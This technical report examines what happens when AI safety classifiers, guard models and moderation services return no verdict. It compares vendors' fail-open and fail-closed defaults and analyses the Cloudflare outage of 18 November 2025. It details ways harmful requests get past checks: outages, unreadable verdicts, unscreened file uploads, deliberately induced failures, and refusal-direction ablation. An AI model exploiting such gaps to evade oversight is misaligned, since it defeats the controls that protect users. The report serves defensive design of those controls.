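# Fail-open and fail-closed behavior when AI safety classifiers, moderation services or audit logs fail

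## What do "fail open" and "fail closed" mean for an AI assistant?

An AI assistant offered to the public usually combines a language model with separate software that reads what users type, reads what the model writes back, approves or refuses the actions it proposes, and keeps a record. Any of these pieces of software can break while the model keeps working. For example, a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless) may crash, answer too slowly, or turn requests away because too many have arrived at once, leaving a request unclassified. The system fails open if it processes the request anyway and fails closed if it stops the request.

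In this report, a safety check is any component outside the main model that inspects a prompt, an output or a proposed action and returns a verdict, such as allow or block. Vendors and researchers also call such components guardrails, filters, guard models or moderation endpoints. The verdict is missing when the check returns no usable answer. An unscreened request is one that the system serves without a required verdict.

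### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the week's invoices and e-mail the summary to an accountant. An input check first screens the prompt. If it allows the prompt, the model reads the invoices and writes a summary, which an output check screens before the user sees it. A language model cannot send e-mail by itself, so it writes a structured request (a tool call) for surrounding software to carry out. An action check screens the recipient and contents before the software does so. An audit log records each stage.

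Safety checks can run at different points in a system. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), sorts checks by whether they run before, during or after the model's computation. *Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025), a conceptual design with no measured results, sends every request through an input gate, the model and an output gate, and records each interaction in an append-only log that makes tampering detectable.

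| Point in the path | If it fails open | If it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | The model receives a prompt that no check has read | The user gets an error or a refusal, and the model never runs |
| Output check | The user reads an answer that no check has read | The system withholds the finished answer |
| Action check | The e-mail goes out | The e-mail does not go out |
| Audit log | The request proceeds and leaves no record | The assistant stops until it can write records again |

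The model has no row because it returns no verdict, and if it crashes, there is nothing to screen. The log returns no verdict either, but it does confirm that it has stored an entry. If that confirmation is missing, the operator faces the same choice about whether to continue without it.

An assistant can use different settings at different points. An operator might let the input check fail open because the output check will still screen the model's response, but make the action check fail closed because no other check comes after it. The first choice makes sense only if the input and output checks can fail independently. If one classifier service runs both, an outage disables both.

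Two recent designs fail closed. *PolicyGuard* (2026) screens programmers' prompts to coding agents for confidential data. It blocks a prompt if its classifier does not answer within a time limit (ten seconds by default), if the network or classifier service fails, or if the answer is malformed or contains a decision the software does not recognize. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) places an action check between a language model and a robot, and rejects an action if the policy checker has an internal error or the signature is invalid. It also warns against a fallback in which the robot's controller executes the model's raw command when the authorization component crashes. That fallback would fail open, and a programmer could easily write it to keep the robot running.

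### Missing verdicts and wrong verdicts

A harmful request can get past a safety check because the check misclassifies it or because the check returns no verdict. Research on safety checks is almost entirely about misclassification. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models by how often they pass unsafe content and how often they flag safe content. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard-3-8B, a widely known safety classifier, caught 85% of a curated set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of acceptable cases. It caught only 54% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions are meant to hijack a tool-using agent. These figures cover only cases in which the classifier returned a verdict.

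The formal definitions have the same limit. Wang and colleagues define a guardrail as a function that returns "allow" if it classifies the content as permissible and "block" otherwise, which leaves out the case where a guardrail running as a network service returns nothing. They propose five measures: two for attacks that get through, and one each for harmless queries blocked, added delay and memory use. None of these counts the requests on which the guardrail gave no answer.

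In a hypothetical case, an assistant receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its input classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests it checks. But the classifier is sometimes overloaded and returns no verdict in time for 2% of requests. The system fails open, so it processes those requests without a verdict.

Of the 1,000 harmful requests, 20 reach the model unscreened. The classifier reads the other 980 and misses about 10. So roughly 30 get through, and two-thirds of them were never examined at all. A perfect classifier would still leave the 20. In general, if u is the share of requests with no verdict and m is the share of harmful requests the classifier misses when it does read them, the share of harmful requests that get through is

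u + (1 − u) × m

when the system fails open, and (1 − u) × m when it fails closed. Failing closed removes the first term, and the bill goes to everyone else: the system now turns away 20,000 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless.

The formula also shows that missing verdicts matter more as classifiers improve. At a miss rate of 15%, which is Llama-Guard-3-8B's rate on curated violations, about 167 harmful requests get through, and only 20 of them are unscreened. If an operator then buys a much better classifier but still loses 2% of verdicts, most of the harmful requests that get through will do so because the check was unavailable, which further training of the classifier can't fix. This assumes that harmful requests lose their verdicts no more often than harmless ones. That assumption does not hold if someone can make the check fail on purpose, and 2% is then far too low an estimate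 for harmful requests.

### When the verdict has to arrive

A blocking check must return a result before the user sees any output or an action runs. *AuthGuard-R* calls for this kind of check when it makes the authorization component a mandatory part of the path from the model to the robot's motors. An asynchronous check runs during or after delivery. For example, the user may see an answer appear word by word while a classifier checks the same text a moment later. If the classifier flags the text partway through, the system can cut off the rest or replace what is on the screen.

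Whether a check blocks is a separate setting from what happens when its verdict is missing, though people often confuse the two. A blocking check can fail open if the system waits until a time limit and then proceeds without a verdict. An asynchronous check can fail closed only in part, because the system doesn't wait for the verdict before continuing. If the classifier stops responding, the system can end the conversation or suspend the account, but the user has already read the first paragraphs. If the check was for actions, the assistant may have already completed one, such as sending an e-mail.

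An asynchronous check that is working perfectly can still permit a harm that a blocking check would have prevented, because its correct verdict can arrive too late. The request counts as screened, since a check did examine it, but that matters little if the action can't be undone. Operators accept this risk because users would notice the delay if each request had to wait for a verdict.

### Why "fail-safe" settles nothing

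The term "fail-safe" has opposite meanings in different trades, so it isn't enough to say that a good system is fail-safe.

The standard illustration is an exit door, which must open in a fire, and a bank vault, which must stay shut in a power cut. Greene explains in *Fail safe vs. fail secure* (The Construction Specifier) that, in the building lock trade, a fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power and a fail-secure lock stays locked. "Fail-safe" here therefore means open. Greene adds that the terms describe the outside of the door, and that most of these locks let people leave from the inside whichever kind they are. Electromagnetic locks are the exception. They come only in the fail-safe kind, and building codes require a separate device to release them because they do not let people out by themselves.

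Software designers may also be able to avoid choosing between failing open and failing closed by setting different rules for different actions. For example, *AuthGuard-R* rejects ordinary robot actions during a failure but allows a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping motion or calling for human help, under a separate policy.

In computer security, "fail-safe" has two conflicting meanings. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines it either as a synonym for "fail-secure", meaning a way of shutting down that keeps the system secure even if something is damaged, or as a way of shutting down that prevents damage to data, property and life even if security suffers. Shirey calls these "opposing design alternatives" and tells writers of Internet documents not to use the word without defining it. NIST, the US standards agency, gives only the damage-prevention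 meaning in its glossary's *fail safe* entry. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* preserves an older government definition that refers to "automatic protection of programs and/or processing systems", which could fit either meaning.

The term "fail-soft" is less troublesome. Shirey defines it as ending selected non-essential functions while the rest keep running. If an assistant loses its action check and keeps answering questions but sends no e-mail, the assistant as a whole fails soft and the action check fails closed. "Open" and "closed" have the advantage of describing what happens to the request without implying that the result is safe or unsafe, which depends on the request.

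### Deny by default

The best-known argument for failing closed comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a paper about access to files. It lists eight design principles for computer security, including "fail-safe defaults", which means that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. Locksmiths use "fail-safe" in the opposite sense. The principle concerns how to write access rules, not how to handle outages, but the reason given for it is about mistakes. If access needs explicit permission, a design error tends to shut out someone who should have got in, and that person complains. If the rules instead list what to refuse, an error tends to let someone in, and nobody may ever notice in normal use.

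Most AI safety checks are of the second sort. They look for grounds to refuse, and content goes through unless they find some. That seems unavoidable for a general assistant, since nobody can list in advance everything a user may properly ask. But the operator can still decide how the surrounding software treats the check's answer. Compare two instructions a programmer might write:

- If the verdict is "block", refuse; otherwise continue.
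- If the verdict is "allow", continue; otherwise refuse.

The two patterns behave identically while the classifier works, so every test that feeds it good and bad prompts will pass under both. When the verdict is empty, the first continues and the second refuses. A system can therefore fail open without anyone deciding that it should. STIG Viewer (2023), a site that reproduces US Defense Department configuration rules, lists a security requirement that ordinary software follow the second pattern, with a failure taking the same path through the program as a refusal. An older entry on STIG Viewer (2015) applies the idea to firewalls and similar devices, which should deny all traffic once they fail.

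MITRE's public catalog of software and hardware weaknesses lists failing open as *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". The entry covers any product designed to fall back, on an error, to a less secure state than other available options. That includes switching to a weaker encryption method as well as letting a request through. One of its examples is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine it is for. When an attacker overflows the switch's address table, some switches start sending every message to every machine, so an eavesdropper can listen. MITRE traces the weakness to a wish to keep products working ("fail functional") and so save on administration and support. It also notes that such design flaws rarely become public because they are hard to fix, so the small number of reported cases is weak evidence of how common they are.

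### Other current uses of the words

Several recent papers on AI use "fail open" to describe a wrong verdict. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tests seven small models as gates that allow or block an agent's actions and incoming messages. In the paper, a fail-open error means the gate allowed something the policy prohibits, and a fail-closed error means it blocked something the policy permits. The fail-open rate is the share of prohibited items that the gate allowed, and the fail-closed rate is the share of permitted items that it blocked.

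Judging a screening model requires both its fail-open rate, the share of harmful inputs it allows, and its fail-closed rate, the share of harmless inputs it blocks. In a test of screening for prompt injection (text that tries to smuggle instructions into a model), one model had a fail-open rate of only 0.7% but a fail-closed rate of 100%, because it blocked almost everything. Another allowed 76.8% of what it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 1.5%. These rates don't show what the assistant does if the screening model crashes, since either model could sit inside software that proceeds without an answer or software that stops.

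*Text2NGAC* (2026) uses the terms in much the same way for a system in which language models turn written documents into access rules. A faulty rule fails open if it grants too much access and fails closed if it grants too little. Here too, the component has run but produced a wrong answer.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) applies the terms to a model's internal refusal mechanism. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends heavily on a single direction in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it reads. Researchers can estimate that direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. When Coalson and Hong removed it from four models, attacks succeeded far more often. They also found that six kinds of jailbreak prompt all weakened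 it. They call this fail-open because the model complies when one part of the refusal mechanism fails.

Their remedy is to train the model to have several independent ways to refuse. They find a direction whose removal disables refusal, remove it, and train the model until it refuses again without it. Then they find the next such direction in the retrained model, remove both, and train again. After several rounds, a prompt that suppresses one way of refusing leaves others working. The average success rate across the six attacks fell to 1.6%, and the trained models complied with 88.5% of benign prompts on average. The result concerns redundancy against hostile prompts and doesn't apply to a classifier that times out, because the model in these experiments always produces an answer.

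In the rest of this report, "fail open" and "fail closed" refer only to cases where a check returns no verdict. A wrong verdict is a classification error, which needs a different fix. Better training data can make a classifier more accurate, but it doesn't help when the server is too overloaded to respond.

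## How does a safety check end up without a verdict?

A verdict can go missing because the check doesn't respond, because its response is unreadable, or because the check was never run. The cause affects what information reaches the calling program, which is the software that sends content to the check and acts on the result. Web services usually report problems with a three-digit status code, but some causes produce no error.

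| Cause | What the calling program usually sees |
|---|---|
| The check has crashed | A refused connection, or a server error (500 or above) |
| The check is too slow | Nothing, until the program's own time limit runs out |
| Too many requests, or an exhausted quota | A rejection (429) |
| The access key has expired | A rejection (401 or 403) on every request |
| The vendor doesn't offer the check in the region the program calls | "Not found" (404), or an address that leads nowhere |
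| The answer contains no recognizable verdict | A success code (200) and some text |
| No check covers the route or file type | Nothing, because the program never calls the check |

### When the check doesn't answer

A crash or a burst of traffic may pass in minutes, but an expired key makes every request fail until someone replaces the key. The overloaded classifier in the earlier example lost 2% of its verdicts. With an expired key, it would lose all of them, and if the system fails open, the assistant would run with no input check while users noticed nothing unusual. The same can happen when an operator moves an assistant to a region where the check isn't available.

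A timeout is more ambiguous, because the check may have stopped working or may only be slow. A slow check may return "block" just after the program stops waiting. A shorter time limit means more missing verdicts.

Rate limits tend to cause trouble when the rest of the system is also under strain. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in the software that connects applications to language models, includes retry rules that make a brief fault worse because each failed request produces several more. It also includes "leaking" rate-limit counters, which go up when a request starts but don't come back down if the request breaks off. The count rises until the limiter rejects everything, even on an idle system. *FailureAtlas* argues that developers design and test such controls for normal conditions, but that the controls are most likely to fail when the model provider is already having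 problems. If so, missing verdicts will come in clusters, and an average rate such as 2% will hide hours when the rate is much higher.

### When the answer is unreadable

A conventional classifier outputs a number for each category, so there is always a result to read. Many guard models are language models that write their verdict as text, which may not follow the expected format. In *CourtGuard* (2026), language models debate whether a response is safe before a judge model decides. Smaller models in this system sometimes failed to produce the required structure, which caused parsing errors.

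Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, counted how often safety checks returned unreadable verdicts. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including purpose-built guard models and general-purpose models prompted to act as guards. On ordinary harmful and harmless content, 32 of 47 combinations of system and dataset produced a label every time. gpt-oss-20b, a general-purpose OpenAI model, did worst, giving no readable verdict on 19.7% of prompts. In most of these cases it wrote a refusal instead of classifying the prompt, and in most of the others its reply broke off too early. Its number of unreadable verdicts varied from 260 to 299 out of 1,400 across identical runs, even with random sampling turned off.

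On jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, gpt-oss-20b lost 24.9% of verdicts. Only 86 of its 4,827 written refusals were on benign prompts. That is about 55 refusals on attacks for each one on a benign prompt, far higher than the ratio of attacks to benign prompts. Harmful requests can therefore lose their verdicts more often than harmless ones even when nobody is trying to disable the check. When that happens, the earlier formula, which assumed equal rates, understates how many harmful requests get through. If the calling program treats a refusal to classify as permission, it will let through many harmful prompts because the guard model refused to discuss them.

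Some replies contain a verdict, but not where the program looks for it. When Anthropic's safety classifiers stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from replying, the text came back empty and a separate field gave "refusal" as the reason. Waibl and colleagues counted this as a verdict of "harmful", but a program that reads only the text would miss it.

*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a similar mistake. Its experiments compared the scores that a guard model gave to possible next tokens (the chunks of text a model writes one at a time), and counted a prompt as blocked if "unsafe" scored higher than "safe". One guard wrote two line breaks before its verdict, so both labels had almost no probability at the first position. Comparing them there gave a block rate of zero for a guard that actually blocked almost everything. The fix was to add the two labels' probabilities and treat a total well below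 one as a formatting failure. A deployed program could use the same test to detect a missing verdict.

A parser can also guess at a missing verdict. To compare guard models, *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) used a parser that looked for a formal judgment and, if it found none, searched for keywords, counting "harmful" as harmful and "safe" as safe. Under that rule, "I can't tell whether this is safe" could be labeled safe and the content allowed. The choice of parser can also change research results substantially. Waibl and colleagues found that one guard model's detection rate was about nine percentage points higher than in a run six months earlier, and attributed the rise to changes in the code that turned answers into labels.

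### Guard models that answer the prompt

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that two guard models sometimes replied to prompts as if they were chat assistants. Young tested ten publicly available guard models on a stated total of 1,445 prompts, including known jailbreaks, harmless conversations and 145 newly written prompts. Each model received each prompt once, with instructions to classify it and a 128-token limit on the reply. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B answered instead of classifying in 13.6% of responses, and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%.

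In one case, a prompt described the user as a VIP customer with unlimited returns, and the Nemotron model offered to process the return and asked for an order number. In another, the Granite model wrote a fake news article about coffee making people immortal. Young calls this "helpful mode" and suggests that the models, built from general chat models, had reverted to behavior from their earlier training.

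What happens next depends on the calling program:

- If it accepts only fixed labels, it finds none and has a missing verdict.
- If it searches for "unsafe" and allows everything else, it lets the prompt through.
- If it searches for loose keywords, the result depends on which words happen to appear in the reply.

Young warns that a guard in this state could become a source of harmful content. This could happen only if the software shows the guard's reply to someone. A program that only looks for a label would normally discard the text.

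The two percentages are rough. Young found the cases with an automated search for long, conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand. The listed parts of the test set also add up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445. Waibl and colleagues tested the same version of the Nemotron guard and got a very different result. The guard gave a readable label for all 1,400 input prompts and failed on only 0.46% of outputs. They used the guard's own input format and didn't test it on jailbreaks, so either difference could explain the gap.

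Some evidence suggests that prompt format affects whether a model returns a usable verdict. When Young tried the Nemotron model with seven prompt templates, most of them written for other guards, 13% to 21% of its outputs were unreadable. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), which had models sort security threats into categories, found more invalid answers from smaller models and from models prompted without their usual chat formatting. An operator who installs a good guard model with the wrong template may therefore lose many verdicts without seeing an error code.

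### Content that no check reads

Even a working check misses content that never reaches it. *Guardrail Behavior*, part of the documentation for AISIX, a gateway that passes traffic between applications and AI models, lists many such gaps. The largest is file uploads. Suppose the user from the earlier example uploads the week's invoices as files instead of pasting them into a message. AISIX forwards the files without running any guardrail, even if the operator has set every guardrail to fail closed. The usage record doesn't flag the gap either, because its guardrail fields stay empty.

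Other gaps depend on the type of content or on how the operator set up the gateway. AISIX doesn't check binary data in live sessions or the reasoning that a model generates before its answer. If an operator attaches a guardrail to one model and then puts that model in a group, requests addressed to the group skip the guardrail, even when the group passes them to that model. A guardrail with no attachments never runs, and an operator can cause this by accident, because deleting a model also removes any attachment to it.

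A fail-closed setting can't close these gaps, because it applies only when the gateway tries to run a check and can't finish. For example, AISIX refuses an audio transcript containing bytes it can't decode if a guardrail that checks responses is set to fail closed. The gateway never tries to check an uploaded file, so the setting has no effect there. The operator has to find the uncovered route and screen the content somewhere else.

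### How a missing verdict becomes "allow"

As described earlier, a program that refuses only on an explicit "block" fails open when the verdict is missing. Error handling and a default value can make that mistake hard to spot, as in this pseudocode:

```
verdict = "allow"
try:
    verdict = ask_classifier(prompt)
on any error:
    write the error to the log
if verdict is "block":
    refuse
else:
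    run the model
```

If the classifier times out, the program catches the error, logs it and continues. The verdict is still "allow", the value set in the first line, so the model runs. Starting with an empty value wouldn't help, and an unreadable answer from the classifier gets through without causing an error.

The same steps can block instead:

```
verdict = "missing"
try:
    verdict = ask_classifier(prompt)
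on any error:
    write the error to the log
if verdict is "allow":
    run the model
else:
    refuse
```

A timeout, an expired key, an empty reply and a chatty answer all lead to a refusal if the program requires the exact label "allow" rather than searching for the word anywhere in the text. *PolicyGuard* takes this approach on the grounds that a missed leak of confidential data is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences a programmer.

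A system should also record why it refused a request, since users and engineers need to know whether the check rejected the request or itself failed. *AuthGuard-R* returns a reason code with each rejection. AISIX uses a separate error code when a guardrail is unavailable and logs the specific failure, such as a timeout at a particular vendor.

A default can also sit in a configuration file, far from the code that uses it. In AISIX, the setting that controls failing open defaulted to "true" until version 0.11.0, so if an operator left it out of the gateway's configuration file, the guardrail let requests through whenever its service was down. The default is now "false", so an operator who upgrades without changing that file can go from failing open to failing closed.

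If the program doesn't catch the error, it may crash and stop the request. The check then fails closed, but again nobody has chosen that behavior. A programmer who later adds error handling to stop the crashes can easily make the check fail open.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

One broken classifier at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, produced both an uncaught error and a default value. The classifier scored web requests by how likely they were to come from a bot (an automated program). It didn't screen AI prompts, but it sat in the path of each request, as an input check does. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem the same day.

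The classifier relied on a file listing the traits, or features, it used to recognize bots. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions, which made a second set of tables visible to the query. The query didn't specify which set to use, so it returned duplicate entries. These pushed the file, which normally held about 60 features, over the 200-feature limit of the software that read it.

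Customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28, and ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, recorded server errors from about 11:30. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and restored most traffic by 14:30. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

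Cloudflare was moving customers between two versions of its proxy, the software that handles each request, and the two versions failed differently. The newer version's code didn't handle a failure to load the file, so the program crashed and visitors got an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero.

Cloudflare's bot scores normally run from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person). According to Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores*, a zero means that the system didn't evaluate the request, not that the request is safe or human. But a customer's blocking rule may only compare numbers. If scoring fails and every request gets a zero, a rule that blocks scores below 30 turns everyone away, while a rule that blocks scores from 1 to 29 lets everyone in, including bots. A default of 99 would let everyone in under both rules.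 Whether the site fails open or closed therefore depends on both the default score and the blocking rule.

Cloudflare said that customers who blocked bots would have seen many false positives, while those who didn't use the bot scores saw no effect. During the outage, engineers switched two affected services to the older proxy because it was less badly affected.

The outage also disabled Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots. The company used Turnstile on its own login page, and the check failed closed, so most customers couldn't log in to change their settings and work around the failure.

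### What Cloudflare changed

On 5 December, a similar mistake caused another outage. Engineers switched off an internal testing tool, and code in the older proxy tried to read a result that no longer existed. The error lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, according to the company's second post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025). The newer proxy was unaffected this time.

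Cloudflare then promised to replace the "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical systems. If a configuration file was corrupt or too large, the software would log the error and either return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. Two weeks later, Cloudflare's recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identified two points at which the November failure could have been contained. The software reading the file could have fallen back on tested default settings, and the proxy could have let traffic through "with a passable classification" when the bot module failed. The second remedy also relies on a default score, but Cloudflare would choose that score in advance so that traffic gets through.

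By May 2026, the policy was less one-sided. In *Code Orange* (2026), Cloudflare announced that the work was complete and that systems would first "fail stale", or keep using the last configuration that worked. Where that wasn't possible, Cloudflare had decided for each system whether it should fail open or closed. It also banned the shortcut that had crashed the newer proxy and used automated code reviews to enforce the ban.

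Failing stale works for a classifier's data file because the classifier can still assess new requests with an old file. It doesn't help when the classifier itself is down, because its earlier verdicts were for other requests. For bot management, Cloudflare chose to fail open if no usable configuration is left, because it considers unfiltered traffic much better for its customers than downtime.

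## What do current AI services do when a check is unavailable?

AI vendors have no common default. Microsoft and Google both let requests through when the filters on the models they sell through their clouds are down. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks actions that its classifier can't assess. Other products leave the choice to whoever sets them up, and their defaults differ.

The table below is based on product documentation, so it shows how each product should behave, not how it behaved in a real outage. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* covers models on the company's Azure cloud. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* covers Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses for Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's *Quickstart* introduces Guardrails, a library of checks that programmers can add to their own applications. Mistral's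 *Moderation & Guardrailing* explains rules that programmers can attach to requests to Mistral's models.

Two of the products are gateways. LiteLLM connects applications to many models and can call safety checks from outside companies, such as the one described in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*. MuleSoft offers a gateway policy that sends text to Amazon's Bedrock guardrails. The table's information on Claude Code comes from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and its list of error messages. The table also includes *PolicyGuard*, the research system that screens coding prompts for confidential data.

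| Service | Cause of failure | Result | Signal to the caller | Configurable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Azure OpenAI filter | Filter down or too slow | Request completes unfiltered | Success code (200) with an error object inside | No setting described |
| Google Cloud: Model Armor | Service unreachable, in error or absent from the region | Request continues unscreened | None described | No setting described |
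| Google Cloud: Model Armor | Template missing from the region | Request fails | "Template not found" | No setting described |
| Google Cloud: Model Armor | Permission or quota problem | Blocking mode reports an error | Configuration error | Depends on the mode |
| OpenAI: Guardrails library | Check fails to run | Request continues | The same value as for harmless content | Yes, through a strict mode |
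| Mistral: custom guardrails | Moderation service fails | Depends on the setting | Error 3201 if the request stops | Yes, for each guardrail |
| LiteLLM: Vigil Guard | Check unreachable | Request stops | Error | Yes |
| MuleSoft: Bedrock policy | Call fails or takes over 5 seconds | Request stops | Server error (503) | Yes |
| Anthropic: Claude Code's auto mode | Classifier unavailable or its answer unreadable | Action does not run | A message, often with the cause | No fail-open setting described |
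| *PolicyGuard* | No answer in 10 seconds, service error or unreadable answer | Prompt does not reach the model | A block | Time limit only |

The products that fail open by default all come from companies that also sell the model. These companies have a reason to keep the model available when a filter fails, whereas customers add a check to a gateway to block content. This explanation is partly a guess, because vendors seldom give reasons. Google comes closest to giving one when it describes its integration as "built for high availability during connection failures".

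### Azure's error inside a successful response

Azure's filter checks both the prompt and the model's answer. If it finds a prompt harmful, the request fails with a 400 error. If it finds an answer harmful, the "finish_reason" field, which records why the text ended, reads "content_filter".

When the filter doesn't run, the response in Microsoft's example still has the success code and the generated text. Its "finish_reason" is "length", as it would be for any answer that reached its length limit. The only sign of trouble is an error object in the response's "content_filter_results", with the message "The contents are not filtered". A program that checks only the status code and the finish reason will therefore treat an unscreened answer as a normal one. Microsoft advises programmers to check for the error object as well.

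An operator who wants this filter to fail closed has to build that behavior into the application. The application can hold back the answer, and any tool call in it, until it has checked for the error. This is easy when the whole answer arrives at once. When the application streams text to the user, Azure returns each segment as the model completes it, so the user may have read part of the answer before the application finds the error. Microsoft's only example of a failed filter is for an answer that isn't streamed.

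Checking for an error object is also unreliable, because a program can check the wrong field. An older version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* page put the object in "content_filter_result", without the final "s". It isn't clear whether the service changed or only the documentation did. In either case, a program that checks the wrong field finds no error and continues.

A safer program would check that the filter ran before showing the answer. According to the older page, newer versions of Azure's interface return a result for each category of harm even when the content passes. A program can therefore apply the earlier rule of accepting only an explicit "allow" by requiring those results.

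In a support thread hosted by Microsoft (2026), users reported that Azure was rejecting their requests because of an invalid filter policy. Replacing the filter solved the problem. One thread is thin evidence, but it suggests that Azure rejects requests when a customer's filter settings are invalid, even though it lets them through when the filter itself is down. Google documents a similar difference for Model Armor.

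### Model Armor's mixed behavior

To use Model Armor, an operator can write a template, a set of rules about what to screen for, and name it in each request. Google may route a request to any of several regions. If Model Armor doesn't operate in the chosen region, the platform skips the screening and the model answers anyway. If Model Armor operates there but the operator hasn't created the template there, the request fails.

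Model Armor can't screen a request if the template is missing or if the service isn't available in the region, but only the missing template produces an error. This may be because the operator can fix a missing template and needs an error to find out about it, whereas only Google can extend Model Armor to another region. Google Cloud doesn't offer this explanation, but it does warn that skipped screening "can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses".

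Google counts an exhausted quota as a configuration error, even though heavy traffic can cause it. Google says the blocking mode "will still report" configuration errors, which suggests but doesn't state that the request fails. Heavy traffic could also make Model Armor unreachable, and then the request goes through. The outcome may therefore depend on whether Model Armor rejects the call or fails to answer it.

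The standard command for turning on project-wide protection starts the integration in inspect-only mode rather than blocking mode. Model Armor then records violations without stopping them, so an outage leaves a gap in the record but doesn't reduce protection.

How an operator sets up Model Armor also affects whether another check remains during an outage. Google's platform has its own safety filters, but it ignores them when a request names a Model Armor template. If Model Armor then goes down, neither check examines the request, unless Google switches its own filters back on, which the documentation doesn't mention. An operator can instead apply Model Armor to a whole project through floor settings. The platform's filters, if configured, then run alongside Model Armor and should keep running when it goes down. Google doesn't discuss outages under floor settings, but this follows from its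 published order of precedence.

### OpenAI's library and Agents SDK

OpenAI's Guardrails library sits between an application and the model. Each check reports whether it triggered a "tripwire", meaning that it found a violation. If a check fails to run, the library by default reports that the tripwire did not trigger, as it would for harmless content, and allows the unchecked content through. OpenAI documents the same default for the JavaScript version of the library.

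OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe" and the strict alternative "fail-secure", using the words as locksmiths do, not as Saltzer and Schroeder did.

OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of a failure. Like an expired key, a mistyped name disables the check on every request until someone corrects it, while the application keeps answering as if the check had found nothing wrong.

Mend, a software security company, has a guardrail library with the same two modes and the same default. According to Mend's *Error handling*, a check that breaks returns "enforcement_triggered=False" along with "execution_failed=True" and the original error. The application can keep serving users and still count the unscreened requests. OpenAI's quickstart shows only the false tripwire value, so a programmer who follows it wouldn't know to look for anything else.

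In OpenAI's strict mode, a broken check raises an error in the calling program. The quickstart's sample program handles only the error for a detected violation. If a programmer turned on strict mode and changed nothing else in the sample, the program would probably crash during an outage, stopping the request without giving the user an explanation.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a separate toolkit for building agents, handles a broken check differently from the Guardrails library. When a check raises an error of its own, the SDK passes the error to the calling program and the run ends, according to the description of a proposed change to the SDK (GitHub, 2026). Other checks that are still running may continue in the background. The proposed change would cancel them before passing on the error. Moving a check from the Guardrails library to the SDK can therefore make it fail closed instead of open,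 even if the programmer doesn't edit the check.

Whether a crashed input check stops the agent in time depends on when the check runs. The SDK can finish the check before the agent starts (blocking) or run both at once (parallel). If a parallel check crashes, the error may arrive after the agent has already used a tool. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking checks when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more.

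Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, written by a security vendor for its own add-on, tells programmers not to raise an error inside a check on an individual tool call, because the error either halts the whole run or disappears into the SDK's default error handler. Arcjet's add-on returns an explicit rejection instead. If it can't reach a decision and the operator has chosen "deny" for that case, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives a refusal it can read.

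### Mistral's switch

Mistral lets programmers attach moderation rules, called guardrails, to a request and use the "block_on_error" setting to choose whether a failure in each guardrail should stop the request. Mistral turns the setting on in all its examples but doesn't state what happens if a programmer leaves it out, so it is safer to set it every time.

A request can include several guardrails with different settings. For example, a programmer might want the jailbreak check to fail closed and the financial advice check to fail open. But the same moderation model runs both by default, so during an outage the jailbreak check blocks the request even though the financial advice check would allow it.

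Mistral distinguishes a violation from an outage. For a violation, it returns the categories and scores that led to the block. For an outage, it returns error 3201 with a message that the moderation request failed, but it also labels the error "invalid_request_error". A monitoring program that sorts errors by this label would count an outage at Mistral as a mistake by the customer.

These guardrails check only input. If one fails open, there is no similar check on the answer to catch what it missed, unless the programmer separately sends the answer to Mistral's moderation service.

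### Gateways and the checks behind them

LiteLLM's integrations mostly block when a check is unreachable, as AISIX now does. The setting that controls this has a different name in each integration. It is "unreachable_fallback" for Vigil Guard and "block_on_error" for PromptGuard. *PANW Prisma AIRS guardrail enhancements*, a change proposed on GitHub for a Palo Alto Networks check, uses "fallback_on_error" and lists an "unscanned" header among its additions.

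LiteLLM's general-purpose interface, which lets any company connect a check, has two settings, and both block by default:

- "unreachable_fallback" covers network failures and the server errors 502, 503 and 504, which usually mean that something between the gateway and the check is down or overloaded.
- "fail_on_error" covers every kind of error, and LiteLLM tells operators to read about error handling before they change it.

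With the narrower setting, an operator can let requests through during a short network failure but still stop them if the check's access key has expired. Turning off "fail_on_error" lets requests through in both cases.

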